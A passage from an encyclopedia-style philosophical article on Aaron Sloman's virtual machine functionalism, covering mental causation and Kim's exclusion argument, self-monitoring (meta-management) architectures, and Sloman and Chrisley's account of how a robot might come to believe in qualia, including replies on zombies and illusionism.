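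But the relaxed test cannot distinguish a threat that causes the move from one that merely accompanies it while the hardware does all the causing, because every possible intervention gives the same result in both cases. Kim thought of causes as producing their effects, for instance by transferring energy, and the energy that redraws the screen comes from the power supply. So the dispute is over whether causing something requires more than making a difference to it. The third premise fails if making a difference is enough, because the charges and the threat can both do that. But if causation requires more, true conditionals alone cannot establish Sloman's conclusion.

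Programming gives some reason to prefer the first view. Sloman mentions disasters that happen because a program failed to check a condition. A missing check transfers no energy, yet engineers count it as the cause and prevent the next disaster by adding the check.

### Recent arguments about higher-level causes

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, object that Kim equates physical determinism with the claim that all causes are physical. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration, but it does not specify which of them someone can change by changing another. A thermometer's reading follows the temperature of a room, but altering the reading does not warm the room. They conclude that physical determinism can be true even if some causes are mental. Sloman gave a similar diagnosis in 2007. This reasoning leaves room for higher-level causes, but showing that there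 are any takes a further argument.

Ohmura and colleagues think that most proposed candidates fail. In simplified form, let *x*ₜ be the low-level state of a system at time *t*, and let *X*ₜ be a higher-level state that it determines, so that *X*ₜ = *b*(*x*ₜ). Suppose the next low-level state seems to depend on both:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, *X*ₜ)

We can replace *X*ₜ with *b*(*x*ₜ), and then the next state depends on *x*ₜ alone. They conclude that *X* is epiphenomenal. The threat to the queen is also epiphenomenal by this standard.

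They propose a system that they think escapes the argument. Its higher level selects equations for its networks to satisfy, such as *XY* = *YX*, and its lower level adjusts itself to reduce the error. The selection follows its own laws and does not supervene on the states that the system adjusts. But a real machine must store the selected equation somewhere, and if the low-level description includes that store, the same substitution eliminates the selection too.

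The substitution also shows less than Ohmura and colleagues claim. It proves that a prediction need not mention *X*, not that *X* causes nothing. The same reasoning would imply that temperature and acidity cause nothing in a cell. The researchers notice such cases but set them aside as differences of implementation.

Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, regards the dislike of giving one event two sufficient causes as unjustified. One possible reason for the dislike is that two laws that each determine the same quantity might conflict. For example, no real numbers satisfy both *Y* = *X*² and *Y* = −*Z*² − 1. In a chess computer, the program's rules and the laws of electronics both determine the next position, and engineers work hard to make them agree. When a stray cosmic ray flips a bit and they disagree, the electronics determines the next position, so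 the two levels are not equal, though both may contain causes. Sloman allows for such failures by saying that conditionals about virtual machines hold only in normal conditions.

Bowes offers a more radical defence of virtual machine functionalism in *Natural minds*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sussex, which modifies both supervenience and the claim that physics is causally closed. Sloman had hoped to save mental causation without giving up either.

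### One event or two?

The philosopher John Pollock avoids the exclusion argument by rejecting its second premise for events. He holds in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem* (2005) that an event in a virtual machine is an event in the computer, just as a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge.

He treats a virtual machine as distinct from the computer it runs on, because two copies of a word processor can run on one computer, and each stops existing when its user quits it. He compares the virtual machine and the computer to a statue and its clay. Squashing the statue destroys it, but the clay survives. If the statue falls on someone's toe, both the statue and the clay hurt the toe, but nobody thinks two things hit it.

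According to Pollock, each virtual state can be realised by any of a class of physical states. If the machine's table has state S1 leading to state S2, every physical state that realises S1 must cause some physical state that realises S2. For example, a word processor has two windows open exactly when the computer is in one of the physical states that realise this. Pollock takes these two facts to be logically equivalent and therefore to have the same causes and effects. On this view, we can include virtual machines in our causal account of the world or leave them out "with impunity".

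This is the simplest answer to Kim, since one event needs only one sufficient cause. It also gives virtual machines less than Sloman wanted, because their causal powers are just those of the hardware under another description. Kim could still ask whether being in one or another of a thousand physical states causes anything, when the computer is in a particular one.

Sloman holds that the connection between circuits and chess is necessary but cannot be derived by logic alone. Pollock likewise says that conclusions about lightning follow from fundamental physics only with the addition of a bridging law that identifies the physical process involved. Scheutz, by contrast, would derive the abstract structure of the game by stripping detail from a physical description. His method is enough to answer the causal question for chess, because whether the queen would have moved depends only on that structure,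 and anyone who can derive the structure can also derive the conditionals.

Minds are a harder case because Sloman thinks no such derivation is possible for beliefs and intentions. He therefore needs another reason to believe the connection is necessary, and the engineers' success with chess does not provide one. Scheutz later proposed a formal framework for relating machines described in different vocabularies, which does not require one vocabulary to be reducible to the other.

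### Metaphor and convention

Daniel Dennett wrote that computer experts let talk of virtual machines pass as true although it is "officially, just metaphorical". Sloman replied that it can be literally true that a program went wrong because it relied on outdated information. A faulty rule is a different problem from a broken component, and replacing the component will not correct the rule.

Sloman found Dennett more congenial in a 1999 paper that Dennett wrote with Shannon Densmore. Dennett and Densmore imagine the philosopher Paul Churchland doing long division with a pencil. To explain why he usually gets the right answer, and why some problems take him longer, they describe the steps of long division rather than the networks of neurons in his brain. A sceptic who accepted this only as a useful way of speaking would still have to explain why this description predicts Churchland's mistakes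 and delays when so many others would not.

Chandrasekharan (2001), in *Varieties of Supervenience*, argues that software is like a dollar bill, which has value only because people agree that it does. In Delhi in the early 1980s, coins were so scarce that bus conductors gave blank tickets as change, and shopkeepers began to accept them as money. The tickets gained a new use without changing physically. If software also needs observers to give it meaning, it cannot explain minds, because a mind exists whether or not other people agree that it does.

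Sloman replies that a virtual machine's existence is a matter of fact, and people rely on such facts when software controls an airliner. An automatic landing system would still lower the wheels if everyone on board were asleep. A certain pattern of bits stands for the letter A by convention, but convention doesn't make one pattern cause another.

The objection is stronger against one of Sloman's favourite examples, the spelling mistake. A spelling mistake is non-physical because it breaks a convention, but a spelling checker flags a word because the word is not in its stored list. If the whole country adopted the "wrong" spelling overnight, the word would no longer be a mistake, but the checker would still flag it. The convention explains why the list contains the words it does, but whether a word breaks the convention has no effect on what the program does next.

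## Self-monitoring systems and private experience

Software can examine what other programs, or other parts of the same program, are doing. Sloman thinks minds contain machinery of this kind. He and Chrisley used this idea to explain why people believe they have private experiences that nobody else could share.

### Why a mind would monitor itself

Suppose a delivery robot is planning a route to the station. Its planner tries the bridge, finds it closed, looks at alternatives, and many steps later comes back to the bridge. The planner could repeat this forever even though no part of it is broken. Another process running alongside it could record what the planner has tried, detect that it is making no progress, and switch it to a different approach. Luc Beaudoin, a doctoral student of Sloman's, called this combination of monitoring and control *meta-management* in his 1994 thesis.

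A designer could build the checks into the planner instead. Sloman (2008) explains in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* why this is usually worse. Every part of the system would have to keep checking whether it should continue and, if not, which other part should take over. This would make each part more complicated, wasteful and error-prone. A separate monitor can do this checking for all the parts.

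The monitor has to describe the planner as a virtual machine. Sloman argued in his 2009 lecture that a system could not usefully monitor itself transistor by transistor, or neuron by neuron. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and a record of their switching would soon fill any memory. It also wouldn't show that the planner had returned to the bridge, because the planner might store its plan in a different part of memory each time. A monitor that records goals and attempts needs only a short entry to show that the planner tried the bridge once and found it closed.

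Even a line of code that tests whether two stored numbers are equal gets some information about the program's internal state. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman set a higher standard for introspection. The monitor must run at the same time as the processes it monitors, describe them in high-level terms such as "difficult problem", and keep lasting records so it can compare what happened at different times. The equality test fails this standard because its result is lost as soon as the program acts on it.

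No system can monitor everything in itself, because each monitor would need another to watch it. Catriona Kennedy reduced this problem in her doctoral work with Sloman by making several monitors watch one another. Her software protected a computer from intruders, and each monitor could detect damage to the others and restore their original code. An intruder therefore had to disable all of them at once. Sloman does not claim that anything like this happens in nature.

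### Three layers

Sloman and Chrisley placed meta-management in a design for a human-like mind called H-CogAff, short for "human cognition and affect". It has three layers, which all work at the same time:

- The *reactive* layer responds automatically to present conditions. A cyclist brakes when a car door opens in front of her.
- The *deliberative* layer represents things that are not present and compares possible sequences of actions. The cyclist works out a way home that avoids the hill.
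- The *meta-management* layer monitors the other processes and partly controls them. The cyclist realises that she has been replaying an argument with her boss, and turns her attention back to the traffic.

An alarm system can interrupt all three layers. It has to be fast, so it relies on crude pattern matching and sometimes raises false alarms. Meta-management can also lose control, as when a grieving person keeps thinking about the dead however hard they try to work. By 2010 researchers had implemented only parts of the design.

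Sloman (2002) says in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* that the layers probably evolved in the order listed. Insects may have only the reactive layer, and rats may lack meta-management. Sloman's conjecture that evolution found such solutions before engineers did also applies here, because animals needed to act in many different situations without one enormously complicated control system. This is plausible for layered control in general, but the usefulness of meta-management does not show which animals have it. Sloman treats that as a question for research.

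### What a self-monitor gets wrong

A monitor that simplifies leaves things out and may also mislead. When a computer copies a folder, its progress bar doesn't show which parts of the disk are in use, and its estimate of the time remaining is often wrong. People make similar mistakes about themselves. Many believe they see a whole page of print sharply, although they can read only the few words near the point they are looking at.

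Sloman suggests that introspection may be as poor a guide to the mind as the theory of earth, air, fire and water was to matter. It evolved to help with everyday decisions, control and learning, for which a rough summary is enough. He also suggests that a fault in self-monitoring could explain why some people with schizophrenia believe their own thoughts come from outside. The monitor would detect real thoughts but misclassify their causes.

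Many philosophers have held that nobody can be mistaken about how things seem to them, which Sloman considers true but trivial. A voltmeter can be wrong about the voltage, but it cannot be wrong about what it reports the voltage to be. Likewise, what seems to be going on inside you cannot differ from what seems to be going on inside you, but it can differ from what is actually going on.

Sloman's comparison works well for judgments about how the mind operates, but it is more doubtful for pain. It assumes that the pain and the reading are two different states, just as a voltage exists whether or not anyone connects a meter. But many people would say that seeming to be in pain is the same as being in pain.

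### How a robot could come to believe in qualia

Qualia are the private, seemingly indescribable ways things appear to a subject, such as the redness of a ripe tomato. Sloman and Chrisley's 2003 account explains how a robot with meta-management could come to think it has qualia.

1. The robot walks around a rectangular table. Its visual system does not go straight from light to "rectangular table". It builds intermediate descriptions on the way, including one of the shape that the table top presents from the robot's current position. This shape keeps changing, though the table does not.
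2. The robot's self-monitoring machinery gets access to some of these intermediate descriptions. The robot can now detect that something has changed even though the table has stayed the same. People can do this too, by gently pushing a lower eyelid with a finger while looking at a tree. The view moves, but they don't believe that the tree has moved.
3. A self-organising classifier sorts the intermediate states into groups according to how similar they are. No teacher tells it which groups to form. Suppose it puts the states produced by ripe tomatoes and fire engines into one group and labels it 2.
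4. The robot uses the label to think about its own states: "I am having a 2 experience." The label does not mean "red", which is a word for the surfaces of objects that everyone can see. It means only the kind of state that this classifier puts in group 2, as opposed to its other groups.
5. The robot tries to tell somebody else what a 2 experience is like and finds that it can't.

The label in step 4 is an *architecture-driven concept*, which an individual's own architecture forms over its history. Sloman and Chrisley contrast it with an *architecture-based concept*, which a theorist defines by what the parts of an architecture can do. An example is "intermediate visual state available to self-monitoring". Sloman compares architecture-based concepts to those chemists gained from atomic theory. People could talk about iron and carbon before anyone knew about atoms, but the theory refined these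 concepts and added new ones, such as isotopes. Unlike matter, minds have many architectures, and awareness in a flea is very different from awareness in a chimpanzee, so each kind of mind needs its own set of concepts.

Experience is also hard to describe because speech and gesture are too slow to keep up with it, as when someone watches water swirl through rapids. This would be true even if everyone shared the same concepts.

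The philosopher Gilbert Harman would object to step 2. He asked readers to look at a tree and try to attend to the features of their experience, and predicted that they would find only features of the tree. Chrisley and Sloman disagree. When they attend to their experience of looking at a computer monitor, they find a region of more legible detail around the point they are looking at, which moves with their gaze. They do not experience this as a feature of the monitor. They acknowledge that the example doesn't settle a long-running dispute about introspection, but it gives good reason to think that people can detect something about how they are perceiving.

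### Can two people's qualia be the same?

Philosophers have long wondered whether tomatoes might look to one person as grass looks to another, although both call tomatoes red. Sloman and Chrisley think this question makes no sense if it is about architecture-driven concepts. Robot A's label 2 gets its meaning from A's classifier, which sorts A's internal states and has no connection to robot B's. A can ask whether B has a state related to B's concepts as 2 is related to A's, but not whether B has a 2 experience, even if B has the same design and history.

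They compare this to asking whether two places are the same when each belongs to a different moving frame of reference. A passenger on a train may say that her suitcase is in the same place as an hour ago, while someone on the platform where she boarded would disagree. There is no further fact about whether it is really in the same place.

The conclusion seems too strong. An engineer could disconnect A's classifier and attach it to B's internal states, and the classifier would then put some of them in group 2. Sloman and Chrisley could reply that the result depends on which of B's signals the engineer connects to which of the classifier's inputs, and that A's concept does not determine this. But if the robots have the same design, there is an obvious way to make the connections. The comparison then has a definite answer, though in the engineer's terms rather than A's.

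Chrisley and Sloman accept something close to this. Only A's way of thinking about the states is private, since an engineer with the right tools could in principle observe and compare the states themselves. They say that naive believers in qualia are therefore right that something is private, but wrong to think that the states are.

In 2010, Sloman also drew on the distinction between having intermediate perceptual states and being able to detect them. A fly's visual system may produce such states to control a landing and overwrite each one almost at once. Without self-monitoring, the fly could not discover that it had them. People likewise fail to notice much of their own processing. Everyone who understands speech uses several levels of sound and grammar, but usually only linguists learn to notice them all. Asking whether flies have qualia therefore raises two separate questions, what their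 visual systems produce and what the flies can detect.

### Revising the concept or denying that qualia exist

People who believe in qualia usually think that qualia are intrinsic (independent of an experience's relations to anything else), impossible to describe, private, and known directly. In his 1988 essay "Quining Qualia", Dennett argued that nothing has all these properties and concluded that there are no qualia.

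Dennett described two coffee tasters who no longer enjoy the coffee they used to love. One thinks it tastes the same as ever but he has stopped liking that taste. The other thinks his standards are unchanged but the coffee now tastes different to him. Dennett argued that neither man can tell by introspection alone whether he is right, which is odd if people know their qualia directly.

Chrisley and Sloman accept that nothing has all four properties but deny that this rules out qualia. Ancient people had false beliefs about gold but were still talking about gold, because that metal caused them to use the word. Similarly, "qualia" may refer to properties of the virtual machine states that cause people to talk and think about qualia, even if people are badly wrong about what those properties are like. On this view, there could be a fact about which coffee taster is right. An engineer who understood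 the tasters' brains well enough could check whether the intermediate states had changed or only the tasters' reactions to them.

Chrisley and Sloman hold that "qualia" refers to the causes of people's talk about qualia only if those causes are sufficiently unified. Causing the talk is not enough, because something also caused people to talk about witches and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, and neither exists. Chrisley and Sloman leave it to research to discover whether the causes are unified, and they are prepared to agree that humans have no qualia if the causes turn out to be a jumble. They point out that engineers might still build robots with suitably unified states. Those robots would have qualia even though humans did not, and some might insist that they lacked the qualia of humans because they were not biological.

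The fly is a difficult case for this definition because its visual states cause no talk or thought about qualia. They can count as qualia only if they are similar enough to the states that cause such talk or thought in humans.

The philosopher Keith Frankish defends *illusionism*, the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but only seems to. Critics object that being under an illusion is itself an experience (see the survey of theories of consciousness *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). Chrisley and Sloman have an easier reply than Frankish. They compare qualia to the object of an illusion, which is real but looks different from how it is, rather than to a hallucination, in which there is nothing to perceive. They can therefore agree that there is something it is like to undergo an illusion, but only if the virtual machine states really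 are experiences, which the zombie argument challenges.

### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. In 1996 Chalmers argued that we can conceive of zombies without contradiction, so they are possible. If zombies are possible, the physical facts about people do not guarantee that people have experiences.

Sloman and Chrisley can reply by working out what a zombie would be like. Its brain is a copy of a human brain, so it runs the same virtual machine. It builds intermediate descriptions of tables, monitors them, sorts them into groups, and forms concepts that it can't share with anyone. It is puzzled about qualia and, if it becomes a philosopher, may argue that it is not a zombie.

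Sloman imagines a zombie, a working design with every feature of human mentality except consciousness. It even has dispositions to think, want and remember that may never affect its behaviour. He cannot see what anyone could add that would make a difference. He compares the supposed missing ingredient to the speed at which the whole universe, including every measuring device, is moving left. That phrase is grammatical, but he thinks it is incoherent.

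This reply greatly weakens one reason for believing in zombies. Many people feel certain that their own experience is more than information processing. But a zombie would feel, or at least say it felt, equally certain, because the same brain processes would lead it to say so. The certainty is therefore poor evidence that experience involves anything beyond information processing.

But the reply does not show that zombies are incoherent. Chalmers already accepts that his zombie twin would make all the same claims he does. The reply assumes that having the states that cause these claims is the same as having experiences, which Chalmers denies. The comparison with the moving universe has the same weakness, because people seem to be aware of their experiences but not of the universe moving left.

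Sloman's idea that the brain implements the mind doesn't settle the matter either. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish two strengths of supervenience. If experiences supervene on physical states only because of the laws of nature, there are no zombies in our world, but there could be some in a world with different laws. Zombies are impossible only if the dependence holds in every possible world. This stronger claim is easy to accept for a chess program, which needs no extra ingredient, but Chalmers disputes that it holds for experience.

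In *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness*, the software engineer Marcel Kvassay (2019) accepts Sloman and Chrisley's design but rejects functionalism. The *meta-problem* is Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why we think consciousness is puzzling. Sloman and Chrisley had already offered a solution in 2003, when they predicted that some robots with an architecture like ours "will discover qualia and be puzzled about them".

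Kvassay says they convinced him that intelligent machines could have qualia. But he also thinks consciousness cannot be reduced to anything else, so he prefers to say that the design provides *proto-qualia*, the structures and functions that lead to qualia when some irreducible form of consciousness is also present. Many theories that treat consciousness as irreducible also hold that it exists throughout nature, and on those theories the robots would have real qualia.

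Nothing in the 2003 account contradicts Kvassay, though he may be wrong. A world with the proto-qualia but without the irreducible consciousness would be a world of zombies. Sloman and Chrisley can rule it out only by assuming functionalism, so they cannot use the impossibility of zombies as independent support for functionalism.

### Robots that disagree about the mind

Sloman proposed that a good theory of the human mind should explain how some intelligent people can believe in qualia while others think the idea is nonsense. This test does not require prior agreement about qualia, because everyone in the debate must accept that both groups exist.

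To pass Sloman's test, engineers must produce a single design for a robot that learns and develops. Some robots of this design should notice facts about themselves and describe them much as Chalmers does. Others, after studying philosophy, physics or psychology, should decide with Dennett that such talk is misguided. Every feature of the design must be useful for something other than producing these opinions, as self-monitoring is useful to a planner that gets stuck. Sloman wanted to extend the test to disputes about free will, causation and whether a mind needs a body. He wrote in 2010 that no design had yet come close to passing.

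A chatbot can now argue for either side of the debate about qualia, but it learned the arguments from people's writing. Sloman's test requires a robot's belief in qualia to come from what it detects in itself.

If robots of the same design came to disagree about qualia, that would show that useful machinery and different histories are enough to produce the dispute. It would count against the claim that only real, irreducible qualia could explain why people believe in them. It would not by itself show which robots were right, because the same kind of brain also produces both people who believe in astrology and people who don't.

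However, the designers would have an advantage over philosophers who argue about humans, because they could look up which internal states a robot was describing and check its claims about them. If it said that its concepts could not be shared, they could confirm that its classifier had formed them without reference to anything outside. If it said that its experiences had no connection with its information processing, they could show it the states that had caused the remark. They could not check in this way whether the robot had experiences at all, and Kvassay could still say that proto-qualia had produced the entire dispute.
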